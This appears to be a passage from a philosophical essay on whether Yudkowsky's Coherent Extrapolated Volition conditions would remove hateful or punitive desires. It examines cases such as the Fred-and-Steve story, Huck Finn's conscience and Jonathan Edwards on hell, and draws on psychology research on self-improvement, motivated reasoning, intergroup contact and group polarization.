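If the punisher considered all the arguments, she would also find some that support her. Jeramy Gee's dissertation, *Retributive Hatred as a Reactive Moral Attitude* (2014), defends hatred of wrongdoers for what they did and for the character that led them to do it. Such hatred includes a wish for the wrongdoer to suffer as an end in itself, not as a deterrent, and that wish is a malicious want in the sense used here. Gee reserves the word "malice" for people who hurt others to raise themselves, and he distinguishes retributive hatred from prejudice, which condemns people for things that have no bearing on their moral character.

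Gee's main example is the victims of a brutal serial rapist who never apologized. They demanded the harshest punishment the law allowed. The philosopher Jean Hampton wrote that people find such victims repulsive, however much they sympathize with them. Gee thinks the women may have seen the man accurately. But an accurate view of somebody doesn't by itself justify hostility, so Gee also has to show that they were justified in wanting the man to suffer.

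To do this, Gee starts with what wrongdoers owe. A serious wrong leaves the victim with burdens that money can't remove. The wrongdoer ought to feel guilt and shame, apologize, and in bad cases take on some hardship for the victim's sake. It is part of the point that these are unpleasant for him. If he refuses, the victim's claim remains, and Gee argues that she may keep demanding that he suffer, or at least hoping that he will.

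Jeffrie Murphy had earlier given a shorter defense of such hatred. He argued that people who don't resent being wronged lack self-respect, and that if it is permissible to punish criminals, it must be permissible to want them punished. Gee objects that what a court may do doesn't settle what an individual may feel. He cites a group of colonial New Englanders who still wanted a repentant criminal punished after they had stopped hating him. They would hold a reconciliation feast for him and take him to the gallows the next day.

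A punisher who started with only a gut feeling could finish a year of reading like this with a theory. But if she followed Gee's argument closely, she would probably want less punishment. He ties the hardship to the nature of the wrong, and he justifies hostility by the wrongdoer's refusal to make amends. It is hard to justify endless pain on those grounds, especially for a murderer who repented long ago. She might turn to theologians who have argued that the damned keep sinning in hell and so keep earning their punishment. Nobody has run the experiment and my guess is worth little, but it looks easier to persuade her that the punishment should end than that it was never deserved.

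### Clever people and unwelcome conclusions

Psychologists have found that simply thinking about someone can make dislike stronger. In a 1973 experiment by Sadler and Tesser, participants heard a recording of either a pleasant or an unpleasant partner. Some then had time to think about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who could think came to like the pleasant partner more and the unpleasant partner less. A few minutes in a laboratory is very different from a year of careful thought, but the result fits the common experience of brooding over an enemy.

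Greater skill may not help if people use it to defend what they already believe, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, by Dan Kahan and colleagues, tested this by giving about 1,100 Americans a table of numbers that was easy to misread. For some participants the table showed whether a skin cream cured a rash, and for others it showed whether banning concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream table, but on the handgun table they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. As a result, the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed the most. Kahan argued that skilled people check the numbers carefully only when the obvious answer is unwelcome.

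The finding became famous, but attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large, representative American sample. The evidence is therefore too weak to assume that cleverer people are more biased. But the weaker claim that cleverness doesn't reliably cure bias is enough to cast doubt on the hope that more brainpower will end hatred.

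In the version of the condition where the machine only gives the punisher a year to think, she can spend it collecting reasons to hate murderers. In the version where she has to consider all the arguments, she can't skip the ones she dislikes, although she may still judge those arguments more harshly than the rest.

### Which argument comes first

Even someone who considers every argument has to consider them in some order. Suppose the punisher reads Singer first and learns to distrust the feeling that murderers deserve pain. When she gets to Gee, who relies on that feeling, his case will seem weak. If she reads Gee first, she may come to regard desert as one of the few things she is sure of, and reject Singer's argument because it leaves no room for desert. She could read the same pages with equal care in either order and end up with opposite views. Her mood when she read each one might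 matter as well.

Ten arguments can come in more than three and a half million orders. The machine could try many of them, show her where each one led, and ask which result she trusts most. But she would need to read about the results in some order too. She couldn't read millions of them, so the machine would have to summarize, which would give it another chance to influence her.

Yudkowsky recognizes that small causes can have large effects, and remarks that a bird chirping at the programmers' window might change humanity's destiny. In response, he proposes measuring the spread of possible outcomes and leaving unpredictable choices open.

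On Arbital he discusses a smaller case, a person who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. The machine could work out what this person would ask for after learning that his preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with how someone explained this to him, the machine could fall back on what he would pick from all three, or on what he would enjoy most, or let him choose his own toppings and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. These fallbacks are sensible for pizza, but for the punisher, going by what she would pick from all the options would bring back her original wish for hell, and letting her choose would let her decide what happens to the murderers.

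### What a year of thinking would change

The follower is the most likely of the five to give up his hatred at this stage. He may not mind having copied it from the town, but when he thinks it through, he will ask whether that gives him any reason to want the sect humiliated. If all he can say is that its members are not like his own people, they could say the same about him, and Singer's argument applies. He might look for a better reason so he can keep agreeing with his friends, and the town has probably had generations to come up with one.

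The father might also benefit. If he still hates the villagers after learning about the latrine, he can go over what they did and find nothing to hold against them. He would then have no excuse for hating them, though he may continue out of ten years' habit.

The ashamed hater already thinks her envy is vile, so she doesn't need an argument against it. A year of thought might show her that her sister's ruin would not improve her own life, but she probably suspects this already and still enjoys bad news about her sister. Her best hope is her wish to be rid of the feeling, which the next condition covers.

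### Valid arguments and mere persuasion

On Arbital, Yudkowsky lets people consider more arguments only if the arguments aren't "hacking my brain". He imagines a pattern of rotating spirals that changes a person's mind by exploiting a quirk of the brain. A pill that makes murder seem right doesn't make it right, and he wants to treat the spirals the same way. The machine therefore has to separate valid arguments from those that merely change minds, and he wants it to do this using conditions we would endorse.

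Hardly anyone would defend the spirals. A sermon that frightens the punisher into mercy is a harder case, and so is a murderer's mother weeping in front of the punisher. Brandt would have excluded the sermon because he barred evaluative language from his therapy, but a priest might consider it the only argument that mattered.

If the machine uses each person's own standards for what counts as a valid argument, the punisher may dismiss every plea for the wicked as a temptation, and then no argument for mercy could change her mind. The al-Qaeda programmers, unlike the atheist, would accept a quotation from the Qur'an as a valid argument. Yudkowsky suggests that the machine work in rounds, first working out what definition of wisdom a person would choose if she knew more and thought faster, and then what definition that wiser person would choose. But the machine can't finish the first round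 without a rule about which arguments she may hear.

On Arbital, he compares moral opponents to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but agree that experiments should settle it. Most moral opponents do share some rules of reasoning, such as that contradictions are a fault and that a conclusion doesn't count if a drug caused it. Such minimal rules are close to neutral, but the coherent Caligula can obey all of them. A designer could add a rule that sound reasoning must be impartial, so that "because I enjoy it" never justifies hurting someone else. This would rule out the sadist, but only because the designer had written a moral view into the rules of reasoning.

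## If we were the people we wished we were: hatred disowned and hatred approved

Facts and arguments do little to change the ashamed hater, but she already wishes to be rid of her envy. Under the condition that people "were more the people we wished we were", the machine works out what she would want if she had the character she would like to have, and a woman with that character wouldn't want her sister ruined.

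Being the people we wished we were is the first condition that can remove a hateful want that doesn't rest on a mistake. Yudkowsky introduces it by noting that we all have parts of ourselves we would change if we could. He distinguishes "human", meaning what we are, from "humane", meaning what we, being human, wish we were, and he wants extrapolation to include both. By his definition, being humane depends only on what a person wishes to be, though the word suggests kindness, so a man who wishes he were harder becomes more humane by becoming harder.

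### Fred decides to kill Steve

Yudkowsky explains the condition with a story about Fred and Steve. In the simpler version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says that killing Steve for Fred would not be helping Fred. His own ethics would lead him to refuse in any case, but he wants to know whether the killing would count as help.

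In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve. When asked why, he says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. If that were his only reason, Fred wouldn't be malicious. The machine then looks inside his mind and finds that he believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill. He also hopes to become a celestial being who hates nobody, and the machine expects this hope to deepen over the years. But it also finds that Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that he made up the story about protecting people to justify it. The machine then works out what Fred would think if he hated Steve less. He would reject the killing and be horrified at the Fred who planned it.

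Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He admits that today's Fred would need some persuading. But he suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, regretting a murder after losing the hatred behind it would seem as ordinary as regretting the choice of box A.

The horror is the most striking part of the story, but it can't settle the matter alone, because the machine produces it by turning down Fred's hatred. If the machine turned down his pity instead, Fred might be disgusted that he had ever hesitated. Fred's hope of outgrowing hatred gives the machine a reason to adjust the hatred and leave the pity alone.

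Once Fred knows his real motive, his belief that hatred is never a reason to kill is enough to make him call off the murder, because he has no reason left that he accepts. But the belief is only about killing, so someone can hold it while hoping that lightning strikes Steve. The discovery that Fred made up his story matters only because the story was false. If Fred would want Steve stopped even without hating him, turning down the hatred would leave the plan in place, and the machine would have to look for a gentler way to stop Steve.

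Now suppose that Fred does not hope to outgrow his hatred. He still thinks it wrong to kill out of hatred, and he has still deceived himself about his motive, but he is content to hate his enemies. He will call off the murder when he learns that hatred is his motive. But because he has no wish to hate less, he will still want Steve to suffer, and he would be delighted if Steve fell ill. If he also stopped believing that killing out of hatred is wrong, he would not object to the murder either.

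Fred could have the opposite hope. Perhaps the celestial beings of his islands are spirits of pure wrath who never forgive, and he longs to become one. He is ashamed when he feels sorry for Steve. The machine reduces his pity, as he would wish, and finds that the resulting Fred is horrified at ever having thought of sparing Steve. It has followed the same steps as in Yudkowsky's version.

Fred's hatred might fade whether or not he wants it to, since many people calm down with age. Yudkowsky wants the machine to consider that people may not want it to do things in their name that their future selves will predictably regret. If Fred will stop hating Steve by sixty, his horror at what the machine did to Steve is a forecast and doesn't depend on his ideals. This might save Steve from many ordinary haters. But other people grow more bitter with age, and for them the same kind of forecast would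 count against the kindness of their youth.

### The man who wants to ban green shoes

Arbital describes a milder case of the same kind, in which a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and is convinced that he is acting out of the goodness of his heart. If he could read a printout of all the emotions influencing him, he would see a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he would change his mind. Yudkowsky gives this as an example of "increased reflectivity", which means knowing oneself better and, to some degree, having more self-control.

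The printout changes the man's mind only because he wanted to be acting from goodness. Another campaigner could learn from the same pages that he is bitter and see nothing wrong with it, because he thinks green shoes are an insult to decent people.

The punisher might also be surprised by her printout. She says she wants murderers to burn because they deserve it, but she may find that she also enjoys the thought. If she believes that only brutes enjoy punishment, this would trouble her. But a bad motive doesn't refute the principle that goes with it, any more than a judge's dislike of a burglar makes the sentence wrong. The machine could test whether she holds the principle by taking away the enjoyment and seeing whether she still wants hell for murderers. If she didn't, her talk of what people deserve was a cover, like Fred's talk of protecting others. Otherwise she would still want them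 to burn, without enjoying the thought.

### Wanting not to want

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of such conflicts in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguishes first-order desires, which are for things or actions, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to crave it. His willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it weakened. A "wanton", in Frankfurt's term, has desires but doesn't care which of them he acts on.

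Yudkowsky has the same thing in mind when he writes that we may want "things we don't want to want". He also includes things that we wouldn't want to want if we knew more and thought faster. A man who is proud of his temper today may, after a year of thought, wish to be rid of it, as the unwilling addict wishes to be rid of his craving.

The ashamed hater resembles the unwilling addict. The sadist resembles the willing addict, and would look for ways to revive his pleasure in cruelty if it faded. Many bullies probably resemble the wanton. They hit people when they feel like it and have never asked themselves whether they would like to be different. The condition cannot change such a person until thinking leads him to form a view of himself, and he might approve of the way he is.

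It isn't obvious why a desire about desires should have the final say. The philosopher Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. The ashamed hater may have picked up her disgust at envy from a sermon, while the envy is her own. She could ask whether she wants to want to be rid of the envy, but she could then ask the same about that desire, and so on. Frankfurt thought people can end the series by identifying decisively with one desire. On Arbital, Yudkowsky grants that greater self-control "raises further questions" about which parts of a person should control the others, but leaves them open.

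This hardly matters for the ashamed hater, because her wish is steady and she would lose only a little pleasure in her sister's setbacks. It matters a great deal for a man whose father taught him to despise his own gentleness.

### Leaving a desire out of the count

Some people would rather not change but still don't want all their feelings to count. Yudkowsky provides for this with the phrase "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". Before the machine works out what kind of AI Fred's volition would call for, it checks whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition, and leaves the desire out if he doesn't.

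This demands less of people than becoming who they wish to be. A novelist whose spite towards her rivals inspires all her best villains might refuse a pill that cured it, and still be appalled at the idea of a superintelligence ruining those rivals on her behalf. She can keep the spite and leave it out of the count. People who enjoy cruel jokes or revenge fantasies are often in a similar position. So is the father, if he can't stop hating the villagers after ten years even though he knows about the latrine.

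People can exclude only their own desires. The sadist sees no reason to exclude his cruelty, and the stranger can't exclude it for him. A designer could exclude it with a filter.

The answer may depend on which version of Fred the machine asks. Yudkowsky says the question of whether to include a desire comes earlier in the order of evaluation, but he doesn't say how much Fred should know by then. Today's Fred believes he is protecting people from Steve, so he would want his decision to count. He would have to recognize his real motive before he could disown it.

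People can also exclude their better feelings. If the punisher thinks pity for murderers is a weakness, she can ask the machine to ignore hers.

### When people disown their pity

Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, examined cases where people's moral principles are worse than their feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck grew up in rural Missouri, where people treat owning slaves like owning anything else, and he has never thought to question this. As the raft nears the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience torments him. He asks himself what Jim's owner ever did to deserve such bad treatment from him. When Jim says he will steal his own children out of slavery if he can't buy them, Huck is shocked, because the man who owns them has never harmed Huck.

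Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, and Huck says he is white. He thinks he has done wrong, and blames it on not having "the spunk of a rabbit". Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favor giving Jim up, and that he has only a feeling against it.

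If the machine had asked Huck in the canoe who he wished he were, he would probably have described a boy brave enough to do his duty, which meant paddling ashore and handing Jim over. Shortly afterwards, his answer would have changed. Huck decides that he would have felt just as bad if he had done what he thought was right, so he gives up on morality and resolves to do whatever comes handiest from then on.

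The earlier conditions might have corrected Huck's ideal. He avoids abstract thinking of any kind, and a year of such thinking could have led him to ask whether anyone can own a person. Similarly, if the follower took his idea of a good man from his town along with his hatred of the sect, he will see any sympathy he feels for a member as disloyalty. He needs to have thought that idea over before he tells the machine who he wishes to be.

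*Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends the view that Huck deserves praise for helping Jim, against James Montmarquet, who held that he doesn't, because he never believed he ought to help. The dispute affects how the machine should treat Huck. If his sympathy was a blind urge, like a craving, he might reasonably wish to be rid of it. If it was a response to Jim as a person, then Huck had noticed something his principles left out, and he might side with the feeling once he understood it.

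Bennett's other main case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. In speeches that Bennett quotes, Himmler praised SS men who had seen a thousand corpses lying side by side and had "remained decent fellows". He feared both that the killers would become heartless ruffians and that they would go soft and have breakdowns. He wanted them to keep their sympathies but act against them. Himmler himself suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor blamed on a lifelong division in his mind.

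Frankfurt gives the similar but innocent example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving for the drug, so that he can understand them, but doesn't want the craving to make him take it. Himmler likewise wanted to feel pity but not to act on it. If he had been the man he wished he were, he would have kept his pity, lost his convulsions and carried on with the murders. Knowing more might still have changed his plans, because he saw the killing as a means to a great German future and believed absurd things about Jews.

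The eighteenth-century New England preacher and theologian Jonathan Edwards is closer to the punisher. He held that sinners deserve endless pain and that God wants it because it is right. One of his arguments was that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime, and any crime against an infinitely excellent God is infinitely bad, so endless punishment fits. Edwards imagined the saints in heaven rejoicing as they watch the damned. They understand how terribly the damned suffer, but feel no pity because they know it would not be fitting. Bennett suspects that Edwards had little pity to overcome.

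Suppose the punisher admires those saints but still winces when she imagines the screams, and is ashamed of wincing. If she were more the person she wished she were, she would stop, and she might then want hell more than she does now. She could also have a gentler ideal, since many religions that teach about hell also praise mercy. If she admires both the saint who rejoices and the saint who forgives, the outcome depends on which she would rather resemble.

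Bennett recommends testing principles against sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experiences in the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. Owen had watched a man choke to death in a gas attack, and he no longer believed that it was sweet to die for one's country. Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. He thinks it was right to fight the Nazis, and that soldiers who saw dreadful things in that war were right not to let their feelings turn them into pacifists.

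This test would have to come before the punisher gives up her pity. If the machine first makes her the person she wishes she were, she may have no pity left to test her principles against. The formula lists the conditions but gives no order for applying them. Yudkowsky would let the machine try a second order of evaluation if the first gave no coherent answer for humanity. But the machine would then be choosing the order that made people agree, which need not be the kinder one.

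### What people say they would like to become

Much therefore depends on how many people wish to be kinder. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that most of humanity lack this wish, but he was relying on intuition and called this "worthless reasoning". Psychologists have since collected some evidence, and most of it suggests that the wish is common but weak.

Sun and Goodwin (2020), in *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people who knew them well answered the same questions about them. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for people's current levels of each trait. Reynolds (2020), in *When deciding how to improve our personalities*, reports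 that 48 percent of participants in one of Sun and Goodwin's samples put becoming less anxious among their top three goals, while 9 percent chose becoming more compassionate and 3 percent chose becoming more moral in general.

These figures don't show that the other 91 percent were satisfied with their compassion. The list had room for only three goals, and an anxious person who wants to deal with the anxiety first may also want to be kinder. The machine could grant both wishes. In *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, Gander and Wagner (2023) surveyed 2,792 German-speaking and 6,787 English-speaking adults about 24 good traits, including kindness. On average, participants wanted more of every trait. How much they wanted a trait depended on its link with happiness, not on its moral value.

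More worryingly, Sun and Goodwin also found that although people generally want to improve most where they are weakest, this pattern was less marked for moral traits. So someone who lacks compassion may be hardly more eager to gain it than someone who already has plenty. This may be because, as Leach and Iyer (2023) suggest in their review of research on moral improvement, people's wish to see themselves as consistent and already good can overpower their desire to improve.

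When people do want to be more moral, they often want to be kinder. *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral* reports two studies in which 1,818 participants described one change that would make them more moral. They mentioned compassion most often, but doing more good was a more common goal than doing less harm. Someone may picture a better self who gives more to charity without thinking of giving up a grudge.

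All of these people answered questions about changes that would require nothing of them. *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve themselves. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they rated kindness the most fundamental of the listed traits, followed by empathy, and the worry they mentioned most was losing their authenticity.

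Some readers took this to mean that few people want more empathy. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) objected that the studies don't support this claim because they measured willingness to take drugs. A person can want to be kinder but not want to take a pill for it. The objection matters here because the machine only predicts what an improved person would want, without giving anyone a pill.

Riis and colleagues also found that participants' reluctance to enhance fundamental traits disappeared when advertising slogans presented a drug as enabling people to be who they really were. The punisher's volition could likewise depend on how the machine put the question. She might refuse if asked whether she wanted to become a more merciful person, but agree if asked whether she wanted to be more fully the merciful person she already was at heart.

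### People who like being ruthless

We can learn little about anyone like the sadist from surveys of ordinary people. Researchers have come closest by studying the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy (callousness and lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The psychologist Nathan Hudson asked more than 460 students, with an average age of 20, whether they wanted to change these traits, and followed them for four months. According to Medical Xpress' *A surprising way to tamper with ugly 'Dark Triad' personality traits* (2022), most high scorers did not want to change their narcissism or psychopathy, and most wanted to become more Machiavellian. Yet they also wanted to be more agreeable, meaning kinder, more considerate and more helpful.

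Hudson guesses that such people do want to be nice but find manipulation useful. If he is right, this is good news for the proposal, because people who manipulate others only to get ahead have less reason to do it when a superintelligence can provide what they want. But people who are good at manipulation may instead want to be agreeable because charm helps them manipulate others, and someone with that motive would have given the same answer.

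Hudson also gave the students small tasks, such as giving to charity some money they would normally have spent on themselves. Tasks meant to make people more agreeable reduced all three dark traits, even in students who had said they wanted more of them, so practice can soften some people who don't ask for it. That would not justify a machine in extrapolating these students that way, because the condition follows people's wishes about themselves, and they had wished for the opposite. The students had also only scored high on a 27-item questionnaire and were not a clinical group. *Do people want to change antagonistic personality traits* (2025), a review of the research, reports that interventions have generally struggled to make people more agreeable.

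Sleep, Lynam and Miller surveyed 497 American adults, about half of whom screened positive for a personality disorder. Dolan (2021) reports in *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments* that about 23 percent wanted to be more antagonistic, which in this study meant more manipulative, deceitful and grandiose. Only 8 percent wanted more negative emotion. One participant admitted that antagonism had damaged their relationships but said that aggression often led to promotions. People like this want to win, and hurting others is a by-product, so the result is better evidence of egoism than of malice.

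Psychologists seem not to have asked people who enjoy cruelty whether they would like to stop enjoying it. PsyPost's *Narcissists, psychopaths, and sadists often believe they are morally superior* describes a study of how people with such traits judge their own morality. People who already think they are morally better than most have little reason to wish they were better. That makes the sadist in the test believable, but it doesn't show how common such people are.

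### Asking a kinder self

Yudkowsky rules out having the machine make the sadist kind before asking what he wants. The machine can't ask "what definition of flongy you would choose if you were flongier", because it would already need a definition of "flongy" to make anyone flongier. The same goes for "wiser" and "better". If the programmers supplied a definition that included kindness, the reformed sadist would only be repeating what they had put into him. He would presumably be glad of the change, but the ashamed hater would be just as pleased with her cruelty if the machine made her crueler.

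Asking a less hateful Fred whether hatred is bad would be circular if the machine had picked him for being less hateful. Fred's hope matters so much because it avoids this circularity. The machine may consult the less hateful Fred because the present Fred, who still hates Steve, hopes to become less hateful.

Yudkowsky's method of working in rounds avoids this circle, and the rounds can continue until a person's definition of wisdom stops changing. The ashamed hater's definition soon stops changing, because once she has lost her envy, she doesn't want it back. But the sadist's definition is stable from the start, because he already is the person he wishes he were. A stable definition shows that a person approves of what he has become, whatever that is.

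The punisher's views could change a great deal. Suppose she admires judges slightly sterner than herself and, each time she becomes like the judges she admires, starts to admire sterner ones. After many rounds she could want punishments that would horrify her today. If she instead admires judges slightly more merciful than herself, the same process could lead her to stop wanting anyone sent to hell. A small difference in her initial ideals would decide what happens to the people she wants to punish.

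### Neutral between people, but not within them

The al-Qaeda programmers could accept this condition as readily as the atheist could, because each of them expects to become a better man by his own standards. They could not accept it if Yudkowsky changed it to "if we were kinder than we are". That version would protect the stranger from the sadist and Jim from Huck's conscience, but it would build in the preference for compassion that Yudkowsky refused to include, and the programmers could propose "if we were more devout" instead. A neutral machine has to follow Fred as faithfully if he hopes to become a spirit of wrath as it would if he hoped to hate nobody.

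Even then, it is neutral only between people, because within each person it favors ideals over feelings. Huck could state his principles but had no words for what he felt about Jim, so if a machine asked him who he wished to be, his answer would include only the principles. A designer could try to correct this by letting people's feelings count against their ideals, but then the ashamed hater's envy would count too. To give weight to Huck's pity and none to her envy, the designer would have to decide which feelings are good.

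## If we had grown up farther together: whether company makes people kinder

Huck Finn learned his principles from the people of rural Missouri and developed his sympathy for Jim by sharing a raft with him, so other people shaped both. Under the condition that people "had grown up farther together", the machine works out what someone would want after many more years with companions who also mature.

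Yudkowsky thinks that imagining people growing up together makes the prediction more realistic, because people do spend their lives among others. He also hopes to capture "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness", meaning ideas that spread from person to person and the effects of living together. He believes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and it chills him how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. Most people who grew up with segregation and came to reject it did so through other people, such as preachers and marchers they heard or children they argued with.

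Infants are an extreme case of how much a person's development depends on company. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old's mind contains no plan to become an adult human, and that this plan comes only from the baby's genes and parents. A machine that extrapolated the baby's mind in isolation might produce an enormously intelligent baby.

The earlier conditions could work only with what a person already had, but company can add something new. A man with no sympathy for strangers might acquire it from his friends, but he might also acquire hatred.

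### With whom, for how long and on what terms

Yudkowsky writes of growing up "with humanity" and "with you all", so he seems to want everyone included. But nobody can grow up with billions of people. Fred could know perhaps a few hundred well, so the machine would have to choose which ones. If it leaves people where they are, the follower stays in the town that hates the sect. If it mixes everyone at random, he may never meet a member of the sect or anyone from his town.

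The essay's only figure for how long this growing up should last comes in passing, when Yudkowsky describes watching what a person's opinion would be "after growing up for fifty years". In that time, a town might forget why it disliked a sect, but a quarrel over a fence might also become a feud between families.

The terms on which people meet matter too. The follower could know the sect's members as classmates, servants or prisoners. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when the groups have equal status, share goals, cooperate and have the approval of the authorities. A designer could have people grow up on Allport's terms, but that would mean raising them in a society built to make them tolerant. If the designer copied real-world terms instead, some people would grow up giving orders to others.

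The effect of company also depends on when the machine improves the companions. If the follower's neighbors know more and think faster before he grows up among them, the false rumors about the sect will be gone before he can hear them. If the machine adds company first, he may absorb rumors for fifty years, and by the time it corrects them, his hatred may no longer depend on them.

### The follower grows up twice

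Suppose the follower stays in his town. If he had thought about it alone, he would probably have found no good reason to hate the sect. Instead, he asks over dinner what is wrong with it, and six people answer. Some of their reasons are bad, but he likes these people, and he notices that they go quiet when he objects. After several decades, he endorses the hatred he first copied from others, can defend it fluently, and thinks well of himself for holding it.

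In another version he grows up among the sect. He learns their songs, gets into trouble with their sons and marries one of their daughters, and he never wants to see any of them humiliated in the street. But he is still a follower, so if the sect despises the townspeople for how they have treated it, he will probably learn to despise them too, and may want them humiliated instead.

The formula doesn't settle which version to use. "Farther" suggests continuing from where he is now, which favors the town, while "together" suggests the company of people he has grown up apart from, which favors the sect. He could also grow up among both, for example in a mixed school. Then he might have to make up his own mind for the first time, or he might join whichever side was larger.

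### When groups meet

Psychologists have studied for decades whether contact between groups reduces prejudice. In 2006 Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined 515 studies and found that it typically does, by an average of 0.43 standard deviations. An effect that size would make the average person who had contact less prejudiced than about two-thirds of the people who hadn't. The benefit seemed to extend from the individuals people met to the whole group, and to other groups as well. The conditions Allport proposed for successful contact appeared to help but weren't necessary.

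Most of this evidence came from surveys, and people who are already tolerant may seek out contact. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, noted that only 5 percent of the 515 studies were experiments. They found 27 studies that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day later. The average effect was still 0.39, but in the three studies whose researchers had published their analysis plans beforehand, it was 0.016, close to nothing. They concluded that the question was still unsettled.

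In *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, Matt Lowe (2025) tried to remove the bias from researchers publishing only their successes. He found 41 experiments that had been registered in advance, with 39,623 participants, and counted only the outcomes the researchers had named as primary beforehand. Contact alone had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, roughly enough to raise the share of people giving a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 percent. Programs that combined contact with something else, such as job training, had an average effect of 0.13. In-person programs that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest.

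Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice*, a newer analysis of 61 papers with more than 30,000 participants, finds a larger average effect of about 0.3 and few cases where contact backfired. But it also finds worrying signs of publication bias, so Lowe's lower figure is probably safer.

Lowe also found that contact improved how people treated the individuals they had met more than it improved their view of the group. For example, in an experiment published in 2020, Salma Mousa randomly assigned Christians in Iraq who had fled the Islamic State to all-Christian amateur soccer teams or to teams that included Muslims. Christians with Muslim teammates were more likely to sign up for a mixed team the next season, to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not noticeably more willing to visit a restaurant in mostly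 Muslim Mosul, and their attitudes to Muslims in general did not consistently improve.

In an earlier experiment, Lowe assigned young men in India to single-caste or mixed-caste cricket teams. Playing alongside men of other castes led to more friendships across caste lines, while playing against them tended to reduce them. Growing up together as rivals might therefore be worse for the follower than growing up apart.

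These experiments involved far less contact than the condition requires. The median program in Lowe's review gave people one hour of contact, and half the programs introduced them to only one member of the other group. Years of friendship could have a far larger effect. But long acquaintance doesn't guarantee kindness, since in Bosnia and Rwanda people killed neighbors they had known all their lives.

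People can also learn to live together without coming to want the same things. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that people disagree only because they misunderstand what their better selves would endorse, an idea they trace partly to Yudkowsky's essay. They argue that societies hold together despite conflicts that nobody can reason away, because members share ways of settling them and ideas of acceptable behavior. After fifty years beside the sect, the follower might greet its members politely every morning and still enjoy the thought of their humiliation. His politeness would be enough to keep the street peaceful but not to screen out his malice, because the machine goes by what he wants.

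Pettigrew suggested that contact works by correcting false beliefs, by changing people's behavior until their attitudes follow, by creating friendships, and by making people rethink the customs of their own group. Knowing more would already correct the false beliefs, so growing up together would add mainly the friendships, the changed habits and the rethinking. The follower needs the rethinking most, because his hatred is one of his town's customs.

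### When like-minded people meet

Discussion among people who already agree tends to push them further in the direction they were leaning, which psychologists call group polarization. In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop grouped high school students with others about as prejudiced as they were and had them discuss racial questions. The more prejudiced groups became more prejudiced, and the less prejudiced groups less so. People in such groups hear mostly arguments for their own side, and they want the others to think well of them.

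Polarization can also make people more punitive. In a 2000 study by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, over 3,000 people on more than 500 mock juries considered how harshly to punish companies for injuring someone. Discussion made verdicts more severe when jurors had individually favored severe punishment, and milder when they had favored mild punishment. It generally raised monetary awards, and in about a quarter of the juries, the award was at least as high as the largest sum any member had wanted beforehand.

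An experiment in northern Nigeria comes close to the follower's two lives. Scacco and Warren gave poor young Christian and Muslim men 16 weeks of computer classes, some in mixed groups and some only with men of their own religion. Paluck, Green and Green recount that the mixed classes left prejudice unchanged. Men from the mixed classes discriminated less than men from the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than men who took no class did. The mixed classes mostly avoided that increase.

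Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, argues that morality is "in large part a status game", in which people adopt values partly to gain standing. The wish for approval will lead people to compete in giving if their town admires charity. But it could make the follower crueler, because in his town he may gain standing by proposing a worse humiliation than anyone else has thought of.

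Discussion doesn't have to polarize people. In the deliberative polls designed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public reads balanced briefings, talks in small mixed groups with a moderator, and questions experts from different sides. At one such event in 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend together in Texas. Democrats and Republicans each warmed to the other party by more than ten points on a hundred-point scale. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to enter legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. In 2022, Luskin and colleagues analyzed 21 deliberative polls and found no regular tendency for the small groups to polarize.

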